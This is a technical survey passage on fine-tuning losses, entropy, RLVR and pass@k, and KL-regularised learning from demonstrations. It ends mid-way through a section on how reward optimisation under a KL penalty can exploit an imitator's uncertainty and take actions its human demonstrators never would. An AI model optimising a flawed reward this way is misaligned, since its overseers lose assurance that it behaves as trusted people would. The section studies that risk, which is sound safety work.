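Every token in an answer contributes to the loss, but not every token has reasonable alternatives. After "the area is 5 × 3 =", only one number is correct, but the next sentence could begin a check, a new method or the final answer. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a maths model with an entropy bonus at every token, regardless of whether it had reasonable alternatives. A small bonus had almost no effect, and a large one pushed some predictions towards giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Even a moderate bonus did not reliably improve pass@32.

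Applying the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked better than applying it to all tokens. The average score on three tests of general knowledge and science was 51.3 without a bonus, 50.4 with the bonus on all tokens and 52.3 with the restricted bonus.

Their own method, CurioSFT, adds a second training target to the demonstrated answer. The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, with its temperature raised to increase entropy. The increase at each token is

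0.5 × σ(2(H − 1.2)),

where H is the copy's entropy at that token, in units of natural logarithms, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. A token with an entropy of 0.1 has a target increase of 0.05, and a token with an entropy of 2 has a target increase of 0.42. The algorithm then searches for the temperature that produces this increase, within limits of 1.1 and 1.5.

Raising the temperature gives most of the extra probability to options that were already fairly likely. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.199 and 0.001, a temperature of 1.5 changes these to 0.71, 0.28 and 0.008. Mixing in a uniform distribution with a weight of 0.1 would instead give 0.75, 0.21 and 0.034, which raises the least likely token's probability much more.

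*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) uses a simpler rule, adding (p − ½)² to the cross-entropy loss at selected tokens, where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. A token is selected if the combined probability of the model's two most probable options is below a threshold, set so that about 30 per cent of tokens qualify.

This term also leaves the optimum at certainty. The combined gradient towards the demonstrated token is (1 + 2p)(1 − p) times the gradient from cross-entropy alone. This factor is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.28 at p = 0.9, and reaches zero only at p = 1. Once the model is confident enough to cross the threshold, the extra term disappears and the full cross-entropy gradient returns.

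### Results after reinforcement learning

Both selective methods aim to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The researchers tested them with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 examples to fine-tune two models that were already instruction-tuned, then ran GRPO on 2,069 problems.

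The table gives average accuracy on maths benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. DFT, a method from 2025, reweights each token by the probability the model assigns to it. The first column of results comes from Wang and colleagues and covers six benchmarks. The other two come from Chen and colleagues and cover eight benchmarks.

| Loss in fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
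|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.5 → 53.7 | 43.3 → 56.0 | 22.3 → 35.7 |
| GEM | 49.3 → 56.2 | 40.9 → 55.5 | 20.6 → 32.7 |
| DFT | 48.4 → 54.4 | 54.2 → 55.4 | 25.4 → 31.0 |
| CurioSFT | 51.0 → 58.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SED-SFT | Not tested | 42.3 → 57.2 | 22.0 → 37.7 |

Each new method performs best in the paper that introduces it. After reinforcement learning, CurioSFT scored 5.0 points higher than cross-entropy on this starting model, and 2.3 and 2.0 points higher on two others. It also averaged higher on the knowledge and science tests, at 61.7 against 59.3. Each fine-tuning step took about a quarter longer than with cross-entropy.

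The evidence for SED-SFT is weaker. Its gains are 1.2 and 2.1 points. The reported setting was the best of six that Chen and colleagues tried on the Llama model, judged by the same benchmark average. Of the other five, two did worse than cross-entropy and two did about as well.

GEM beat cross-entropy by 2.5 points in one paper but scored 0.5 and 3.0 points lower in the other. The papers used different starting models, fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning problems, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Higher entropy after fine-tuning is not always better preparation for reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, entropy after fine-tuning was 0.66 for GEM, 0.43 for CurioSFT and 0.31 for cross-entropy, yet CurioSFT scored highest both before and after reinforcement learning.

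### When the leftover probability lands on wrong answers

All these methods try to leave more probability on answers that no one demonstrated, but Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) argue in *Entropy Regularization* for leaving less. They consider tasks in which a checker can verify each answer and any correct answer is acceptable. The error rate is then the total probability the model assigns to wrong answers, but cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the demonstrated answer.

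Their counterexample has three possible answers to every question. Answers 1 and 2 are always correct and answer 3 is always wrong. The demonstrator picks 1 or 2 at random. The learner can choose the demonstrator's own policy, (1/2, 1/2, 0), or a policy that favours one correct answer to each question. A policy of the second kind assigns probability 5/8 to the favoured answer, 1/8 to the other correct answer and 1/4 to answer 3. The learner can choose a policy with any combination of favoured answers across the questions.

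If each question appears only once in the training data, some assignment of favourite answers to questions matches every demonstration. The policy with those favourites gives each demonstrated answer a probability of 5/8, while the demonstrator's policy gives it 1/2. After 20 questions, the likelihood of the demonstrations is (5/4)²⁰, or about 87, times as high under the policy with favourites. Minimising cross-entropy therefore selects a policy that is wrong a quarter of the time, although the data contain no wrong answers and a perfect policy was available. The ratio grows with more questions, provided that they are all different.

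Dhanakshirur and colleagues propose adding λ times the entropy of the model's predictions to the loss, so that training lowers entropy. In the counterexample, the policy with favourites has an entropy of 0.90, and the demonstrator's policy has 0.69. Their cross-entropies differ by 0.22, so the corrected loss is lower for the demonstrator's policy when λ is above about 1.08.

They also prove a more general result for a penalty that approaches the number of answers with non-zero probability. The proof assumes that the demonstrator never gives a wrong answer and that the learner's set of policies contains the demonstrator's policy. A softmax network gives every answer some probability, including wrong ones, so it cannot represent such a policy exactly. For language models, the theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

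The experiments tested the entropy penalty directly, using models that already had instruction training.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cross-entropy alone | Best result with the penalty | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% | 8 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 1 |
| MATH, competition problems | 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 4 |

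On GSM8K, accuracy rose with every increase in λ that the researchers tried. On MBPP, it returned almost to its starting level at λ = 6. When they removed the worked solutions and trained only on final answers, most of the gain disappeared. They had expected this because there were no longer many ways to reach the same answer.

These results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. The counterexample does not fully explain them, because the model's top choice there is always correct, so greedy decoding would make no mistakes. The penalty must therefore also have changed which tokens ranked first. Gains were larger when the researchers sampled from the model, which fits the counterexample.

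### Ten possible answers and one demonstration

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, construct a case in which maximum likelihood does even worse. A single question has 20 possible answers, and the learner considers two rules about which are correct. Rule A accepts an answer y and nine others. Rule B, which is the true rule, accepts y and the remaining ten. Every demonstration shows y.

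The learner has one policy for each rule, and each policy chooses evenly among the answers its rule accepts. The policy for rule A gives y a probability of 1/10, and the policy for rule B gives it 1/11. After 100 demonstrations, the likelihood favours rule A by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000 to 1. The learner therefore chooses almost evenly among y and the nine other answers that rule A accepts, and is right about 10 per cent of the time because only y is correct.

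A learner that repeated y would always be right, but neither policy does that. The failure comes from assuming that the demonstrator is equally likely to give any correct answer, which favours the rule with the shorter list of correct answers.

Dropping this assumption can lead to a different failure. Suppose the learner may use any distribution over the answers that a rule accepts. One rule accepts only "yes" to every question, and another accepts both "yes" and "no". The first rule is the correct one, so every demonstrated answer is "yes". A policy that answers "yes" to every training question and "no" to all others fits the data perfectly and is consistent with the second rule, so maximum likelihood does not rule it out.

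Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight on every candidate rule and never tries to imitate the demonstrator's distribution:

1. Start with a weight of 1 on each rule.
2. For each question, give the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own. Leave the remaining weights unchanged.

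The learner gets no feedback on whether its own answers were correct, but with N candidate rules it makes at most log₂ N mistakes. The learner's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the doubling in step 4 never adds more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never rises above N. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed N. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes. Without the doubling, a simple vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

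In the case with 20 answers, both rules accept y, so the learner answers y from the start and is always right.

One incorrect demonstration would permanently eliminate the true rule, so for imperfect demonstrators Joshi and colleagues use a softer update with a step size γ below 1. It multiplies a rule's weight by 1 − γ when the rule rejects the demonstration and by 1 + γ when the rule rejects the learner's answer. No weight reaches zero, so a rule that loses weight can regain it.

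A direct implementation has to store a weight for every rule. If the rules are the possible settings of a neural network, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues expect that practical approximations exist but leave developing them to later work.

### When maximum likelihood does succeed

Likelihood has a guarantee of its own. Joshi and colleagues restate a result from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), whose paper asks whether behaviour cloning is all that imitation needs. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is one of K policies that the learner considers, and the demonstrator always acts optimally. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that maximum likelihood selects from m demonstrations falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most

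6 ln(2K/δ)/m,

where rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.01. If the demonstrator is not optimal, a weaker limit applies, the square root of the same expression, which is about 0.10 here.

Maximum likelihood achieves this by reproducing the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers, and each counterexample breaks one of the conditions. In the 20-answer case, the demonstrator always says y, but the learner considers only policies that choose evenly. In the three-answer case, the learner considers the demonstrator's policy, but also a separate policy for every assignment of favourite answers to questions. With n questions there are 2ⁿ assignments, so the logarithm in the bound grows in proportion to n. The guarantee is then useful only if there are many more demonstrations than questions, so questions have to repeat.

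Neither guarantee can explain the behaviour of language models by counting parameters alone. If each parameter takes 32 bits, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would need about 200 billion demonstrations before the limit for likelihood fell below 1. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, but their candidates are rules for which answers are correct, not policies. They argue that such a rule can be much simpler to describe than how a particular person chooses among the correct answers.

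### Several answers to the same prompt

Repeating questions quickly solves the three-answer problem, because a second answer can show the learner that the demonstrator has no favourite. Suppose each question comes with two independent demonstrations. Half the time they agree, and a policy with the right favourite gives the pair a probability of 25/64, compared with 1/4 under the demonstrator's policy. The other half of the time they differ, and the policy with favourites gives the pair only 5/64, while the demonstrator's policy still gives it 1/4. On a geometric average, each question favours the demonstrator's policy by a factor of about 1.4.

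*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with unmodified cross-entropy generalise well when the prompts are varied and the demonstrations include step-by-step reasoning.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether varied solutions help when the number of demonstrations stays the same. In one comparison, they fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on twelve solutions per puzzle, written either by twelve different models or all by one. After the same reinforcement learning, the version trained on solutions from twelve models solved more puzzles from a separate collection. For a 4-billion-parameter model, using solutions from twelve models instead of one raised pass@64 on these puzzles by about 18 points. Increasing the number of puzzle types in fine-tuning from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4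 points.

Twelve teachers may differ in quality as well as in method, so Zhang and colleagues also selected solutions from a single pool. Their algorithm describes each solution by the types of step it contains and their order, then picks solutions that are either different from one another or similar. When one model had written every candidate, selecting varied solutions raised average pass@8 on ten maths benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points after reinforcement learning. In another test, on logic and programming puzzles, the model trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved.

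These selections cover the whole dataset, so they do not isolate the effect of having several answers to the same prompt. The comparison with twelve solutions per puzzle comes closer to isolating it, but both versions had twelve solutions and differed only in the number of authors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied demonstrations provide more training signal for reinforcement learning. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if its sampled answers are all right or all wrong. With G samples and a success rate of s, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − sᴳ − (1 − s)ᴳ. A model that solves each of two problems half the time will get a mixed result in 99 per cent of attempts with eight samples. A model that always solves one and never solves the other has the same average accuracy but never gets a mixed result. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions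 had mixed results on 54.7 per cent of a sample of maths training prompts, against 46.9 per cent for the comparison model. The sample had only 64 prompts, so the difference is five prompts.

Developers can also generate the extra answers themselves. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian (2026) has a model solve each problem several times, each time showing it all the previous attempts and asking for a different solution. Fine-tuning on these solutions made the model's correct programs more structurally varied on all three benchmarks tested.

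Returning several answers at test time can also reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers a learner that may return k answers and succeeds if one of them is good. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and a demonstrator gives the correct one 52 per cent of the time. A learner that returns a single answer needs thousands of demonstrations to tell which answer the demonstrator favours, while a learner that returns both needs none, because one of them must be correct.

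More generally, matching an imperfect demonstrator to within ε can require a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² if the model returns one answer per prompt, but only 1/ε if it returns two or more. Returning k > 2 answers reduces the number further, because the part that depends on the N candidate reward functions shrinks from log N to log N/log k. This further reduction can disappear if a single policy has to do well under every candidate reward function.

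### Whether to raise entropy or lower it

Papers report better results than cross-entropy both for the methods that raise entropy and for the one that lowers it, partly because these methods serve different goals. A model that always solves half of all problems and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent whether it gets one attempt or eight. A model that solves each problem 30 per cent of the time scores 30 per cent with one attempt and 94 per cent with eight. The first model is better for a user who will read only one answer, but a system that can check many answers would do better with the second.

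TOFU's maths results show this trade-off, with a higher pass@k but a lower success rate per answer. Chen and colleagues' tests also show it for DFT, which produced the least varied answers and the highest accuracy after fine-tuning but finished behind cross-entropy after reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, DFT started level with cross-entropy and finished slightly ahead.

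Different goals do not fully explain why some methods raise entropy and others lower it. CurioSFT raised both entropy and single-answer accuracy, while Dhanakshirur and colleagues raised single-answer accuracy by lowering entropy.

Differences between the starting models may explain some of this conflict. Cross-entropy training narrowed the very varied outputs of models that had only been pretrained. But in the story test, it slightly reduced the overlap between answers from Qwen-3-8B, which had already been trained beyond pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a specialised maths model with an entropy of only 0.15, which cross-entropy training raised to 0.31. Fine-tuning on answers from another source can therefore make a low-entropy model less certain. Dhanakshirur and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, so their penalty may have prevented a similar increase. This is a conjecture,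 and the datasets and decoding methods also differed.

The two approaches agree more closely about spreading probability indiscriminately. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy bonus at every token, average maths accuracy fell from 48.5 to 48.1 per cent. CurioSFT improved on both figures by adding entropy mainly where the model already gave probability to several plausible continuations. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single answers, so they leave open whether lowering entropy still helps when a system samples many answers and selects the best.

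## What later reinforcement learning can recover

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers each training question several times, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. The algorithm can strengthen only answers that the model produces. In 64 attempts, an answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 47 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but one with a probability of 0.0001 has only a 0.6 per cent chance. Fine-tuning losses that preserve variety therefore affect which answers remain likely enough to appear.

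### How rare correct answers disappear

Most training runs draw far fewer than 64 answers per question. The GRPO algorithm often draws eight and compares each with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If exactly one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.6 and that of each wrong answer is −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that 43 per cent of groups contain no correct answer when the model has a 10 per cent chance of answering correctly. This rises to 92 per cent when the chance is 1 per cent, and to 98 per cent when it is 0.2 per cent.

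All questions share the same network, so updates on easy questions can also make the model more confident on hard ones, even when wrong answers to the hard ones earn no reward. If a rare correct answer becomes too improbable to sample, training cannot recover it.

Wu and colleagues prove that the exact optimum with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so the chance of at least one success in k samples cannot fall. The losses in practice therefore come from small samples and approximate updates.

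Gradient updates also favour whichever correct answer is already more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.6, by geometry with probability 0.3, and wrongly with probability 0.1, and that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. A gradient step on the expected reward changes each answer's score in proportion to p × (reward − average reward), where p is the answer's probability. This is 0.06 for algebra and 0.03 for geometry, so the gap between them grows with every step even though both methods are correct.

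### Do base models know more than trained ones?

In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models new solutions or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Their maths tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

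Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. Its single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while its pass@256 fell. Raising a trained model's sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy did not close the gap between the two. Training on answers from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve, so the network could learn more.

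The best-known contrary evidence comes from ProRL, a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. ProRL kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a newer version of the model, which let small gains accumulate. If each stage makes correct answers 100 times as likely relative to wrong ones, a success probability of 0.0001 rises to about 0.01 after one stage and 0.5 after two, provided that training samples those answers at all. ProRL reports that the trained model solved problems that its base model could not.

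Wu and colleagues checked this for each question, allowing up to 8,192 attempts on maths problems and 16,384 on some puzzles. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both solved another 2,388. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, though both models reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a larger version of the puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

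Wu and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8 per cent with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning scored 66.9 per cent, the base model 63.2 and reinforcement learning 55.2.

### Objections to pass@k

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right final answer by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of finding the right one within 8,192 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions. In a set of school maths problems, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such questions. They also found the same crossover in programming, where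 an answer must pass a series of tests and guessing rarely works. So luck is a poor explanation for their main result, but it is a greater concern with the several thousand attempts that Wu and colleagues used.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that pass@k at large k ignores most of what training improves. The benefit of raising a success probability p is

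k(1 − p)^(k−1),

which is almost zero for k = 256 once p reaches one in eight. Making that answer more reliable cannot noticeably raise pass@256, though the same update may make rare answers to other questions less likely. A fall in the average can therefore hide real gains.

Yuan and colleagues tracked 976 test questions through a standard training run. The base model failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them and solved the other 711 at least once. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of the 265, but by the end of training it solved only 38 of them and could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

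Many of the gains could be sampling noise. Of the 70 newly solved questions, 43 had only one correct answer in 256 attempts, and if a question's difficulty never changed, its only success is as likely to come after training as before. The losses are harder to dismiss as noise, because the base model had answered 32 of the 152 lost questions correctly at least five times. Only three of the 38 final gains had that many correct answers.

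Changing which questions receive updates gave stronger evidence. Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on questions where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Unlike standard GRPO, their algorithm gives every wrong answer a negative reward even when the whole group is wrong, which moves probability away from the sampled mistakes and towards other answers. A less extreme version, which gives most weight to questions with few or no successes, matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. However, it was less accurate than GRPO with one attempt, scoring 37.1 per cent on OlympiadBench, for example, against GRPO's 39.6. Each result comes from a single training run.

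### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Some training methods reach solutions that sampling from the base model does not find. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a family of puzzles on which a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test cases, even with 128 attempts at each (pass@128). After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them.

Designers can also make rare successes common enough to learn from. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a method that shows the model most of a worked solution, rewards it for finishing the rest, and hides more steps as it improves. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts, but given the first 19 steps, it succeeds half the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in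 LLMs* (2026) argues that training on suitably ordered problems can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

Shorter runs mostly fit the sceptical account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The base model could already solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. In a separate experiment, extending training by 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, even when the scoring ignored formatting errors.

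Studies of the networks' internal workings also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes in the output probabilities rather than in how the model represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, linked to reasoning, that appeared only during training.

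The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training, which seems right. Experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues show that models often lose rare solutions under common training recipes, but they cover models with at most 32 billion parameters and do not show that other methods are limited in the same way.

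### Entropy collapse

Researchers often link the loss of rare answers to entropy collapse, a rapid fall in the entropy of the model's token choices. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. The relation between validation performance R and entropy H closely followed

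R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula predicts a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. A model that starts with an entropy of 1 has already made 62 per cent of the available gain when its entropy reaches 0.5.

This pattern was observed in particular training runs and may not hold for other methods. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model finished with 71.0 per cent on a maths benchmark. The best method scored 77.2 per cent, but ranking the methods by score did not give the same order as ranking them by entropy.

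Several remedies change how training updates individual tokens. PPO and GRPO normally stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set fraction, often 20 per cent, in one round of updates. A probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to about 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this limit on increases lowers entropy, while the corresponding limit on decreases raises it. Adjusting the two limits prevented entropy collapse and improved pass@k.

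Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on tokens that are already probable and have a high advantage, since reinforcing these lowers entropy most. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software verl, a 32-billion-parameter model's average score was 45.8 per cent with GRPO, 47.2 with a higher upper clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. But in the later paper *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps with Clip-Cov.

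*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse, and proposes adjusting their weight during training. Sampling at a higher temperature is less effective, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that it only delays the collapse.

An entropy bonus for the whole model has a drawback, as it did in fine-tuning. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of possible tokens and the length of the answers, and restricts the bonus to selected tokens. Zhou compared a general bonus with other remedies on competition maths problems, using one training run for each row below.

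| Training | Correct with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every question | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| GRPO stopped after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| KL penalty only where the base model fails eight times | 28.8% | 73.2% |

The last method samples eight answers to each question from the base model. If at least one is correct, the model trains on the question with ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, the only training signal for that question is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Two further runs gave similar results. Zhou attributes the gain to protecting questions that the base model can solve but rarely does. But the paper's counts are hard to reconcile, since they show an average of 654 lost questions of this kind but only 201 lost questions of all kinds.

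The evidence on ordinary KL penalties is mixed. Yue and colleagues found that a weak penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

The direction of the penalty may matter. Suppose the base model q uses two correct methods with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training reduces the second to 0.001. The usual penalty, D(π‖q), where π is the trained model, is then 0.10, and it never exceeds 0.105 even if the second method disappears. The reverse penalty, D(q‖π), is already 0.37 and grows without limit as the second method's probability approaches zero. It also uses samples from the base model, a tenth of which still use the second method. The usual penalty uses the trained model's own samples, so, as Zhou notes, it cannot directly restore an answer that no longer appears in them. Yuan and colleagues cite studies that apply reverse penalties to questions the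 model already solves.

### When lower entropy is successful learning

When a question has one correct answer, a model learning it should eventually become more certain, but its entropy can rise first. Wu and colleagues give an example with one wrong and one correct answer, where each update improves the model by making the correct answer nine times as likely relative to the wrong one. The wrong answer starts with probability 0.9 and the correct one with 0.1. The first update makes both probabilities 0.5, raising entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. The second lowers the wrong answer to 0.1 and raises the correct one to 0.9, returning entropy to 0.33.

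Variety in wording or method can also remain when the final answers converge. After ProRL training, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent. The entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, but the entropy of individual token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52.

Falling entropy is harmless when probability moves from wrong answers to a correct one and the alternatives aren't needed later, but it is harmful when the model settles on a wrong answer or loses a correct method that would have worked on harder problems. To tell these cases apart, one must check which answers lost probability, for example by comparing the questions solved before and after training.

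### Reference policies that are confident where they have no data

In robotics, designers often clone a policy from a few demonstrations and use it as the reference for later reinforcement learning. The KL penalty then encourages the robot to stay near the demonstrated behaviour while it improves by trial and error. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can fail when the clone is overconfident in states the demonstrations do not cover.

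The clone usually predicts a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ in each state. If the learner's policy has mean μ and the same standard deviation, the penalty is

τ(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²).

Suppose the learner finds a better action 0.5 units from the clone's mean, and τ = 1. If σ₀ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. If σ₀ is 0.05, the penalty is 50, and the gradient pulling the learner back rises from 2 to 200. The penalty grows without limit as σ₀ approaches zero, and it is infinite if the clone gives the better action zero probability.

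The clone's standard deviation σ₀ can reasonably be small near the demonstrations if the expert acted consistently, but it should be large far from them, where the clone has little data. Rudner and colleagues found that in neural networks fitted by maximum likelihood, the variance σ₀² instead collapsed towards zero in unfamiliar states, where the training data did not constrain it. The penalty therefore pushed the learner hardest towards the clone's actions in the states where those actions were least reliable.

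To test whether low variance alone could cause the failure, they fixed the clone's average actions at those of a policy that achieved 60 per cent of optimal performance, and tried variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. Smaller variances produced much larger gradients and slowed or prevented learning.

Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a non-parametric model that bases its predictions on how similar a new state is to the recorded ones. In the simplest case, with one noise-free demonstration at distance d, the variance is

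σ₀² = 1 − exp(−d²).

This is 0 at the demonstration, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3, so the penalty is strict where the demonstration is relevant and weak elsewhere.

A simulated robot hand trained this way, with 25 demonstrations, learned to open a door 90 per cent of the time within 100,000 steps. The strongest earlier method needed four times as many. Rudner and colleagues then gave several reference policies the same average actions and changed only their variances. The Gaussian process's variances led to nearly 100 per cent success, while those of ordinary networks, ensembles and another approximate Bayesian method led to at most 20 per cent before performance got worse. The variances of the ordinary networks and ensembles already had a minimum of about 0.01, so the variances had to increase away from the data as well as stay above zero.

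The Gaussian process takes longer to evaluate as the data grow. With 15,000 recorded steps, it raised the time per training round from 12 to 47 seconds. The experiments all used simulated robots, and Rudner and colleagues leave learning from images to future work. Greater variance is also risky, because a reference policy that permits almost any action gives little protection if the reward is wrong.

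## When an optimiser exploits an imitator's uncertainty

An overconfident reference policy can stop a learner from improving, but one with realistic uncertainty can permit actions that the demonstrator would never take.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that imitates trusted people by Bayesian inference. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator doesn't know what those people would do, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. If reinforcement learning then maximises a flawed reward under a KL penalty towards the imitator, it can make those actions common.

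### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

Suppose the toll driver would never take the two-toll route, and a good imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent. Let q be the driver's behaviour and p the imitator's. The divergence D(q‖p) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, so the imitator has almost the lowest possible log-loss. If a trained policy π copies the imitator exactly, D(π‖p) is zero, but D(π‖q) is infinite because π sometimes takes a route that the driver never takes.

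Cross-entropy training keeps D(q‖p) small, and the KL penalty keeps D(π‖p) small. Neither limits D(π‖q), the divergence that matters for safety. Cohen and colleagues show that the example holds however small the first two divergences are.

An optimiser can also do more than copy. If the imitator gives the two-toll route a separate 1 per cent chance on each trip, taking it every time adds a KL divergence of ln 100 per trip, or about 4.6 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). Over a thousand trips, the total is about 4,600 nats.

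But a Bayesian imitator's uncertainty is often about the driver's whole pattern of behaviour. Suppose that in a new city it assigns 99 per cent probability to "never takes the two-toll route here" and 1 per cent to "always takes it here". The optimiser's first two-toll trip still incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats. That trip rules out the first hypothesis, so the imitator predicts the two-toll route with certainty from then on, and the other 999 trips incur no penalty. The imitator updates on the optimiser's choices as if they were the driver's, much as a language model continues whatever text it receives.

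### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues generalise this example using Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the data, and an n-bit program has prior probability 2⁻ⁿ. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, so simple things have a small K.

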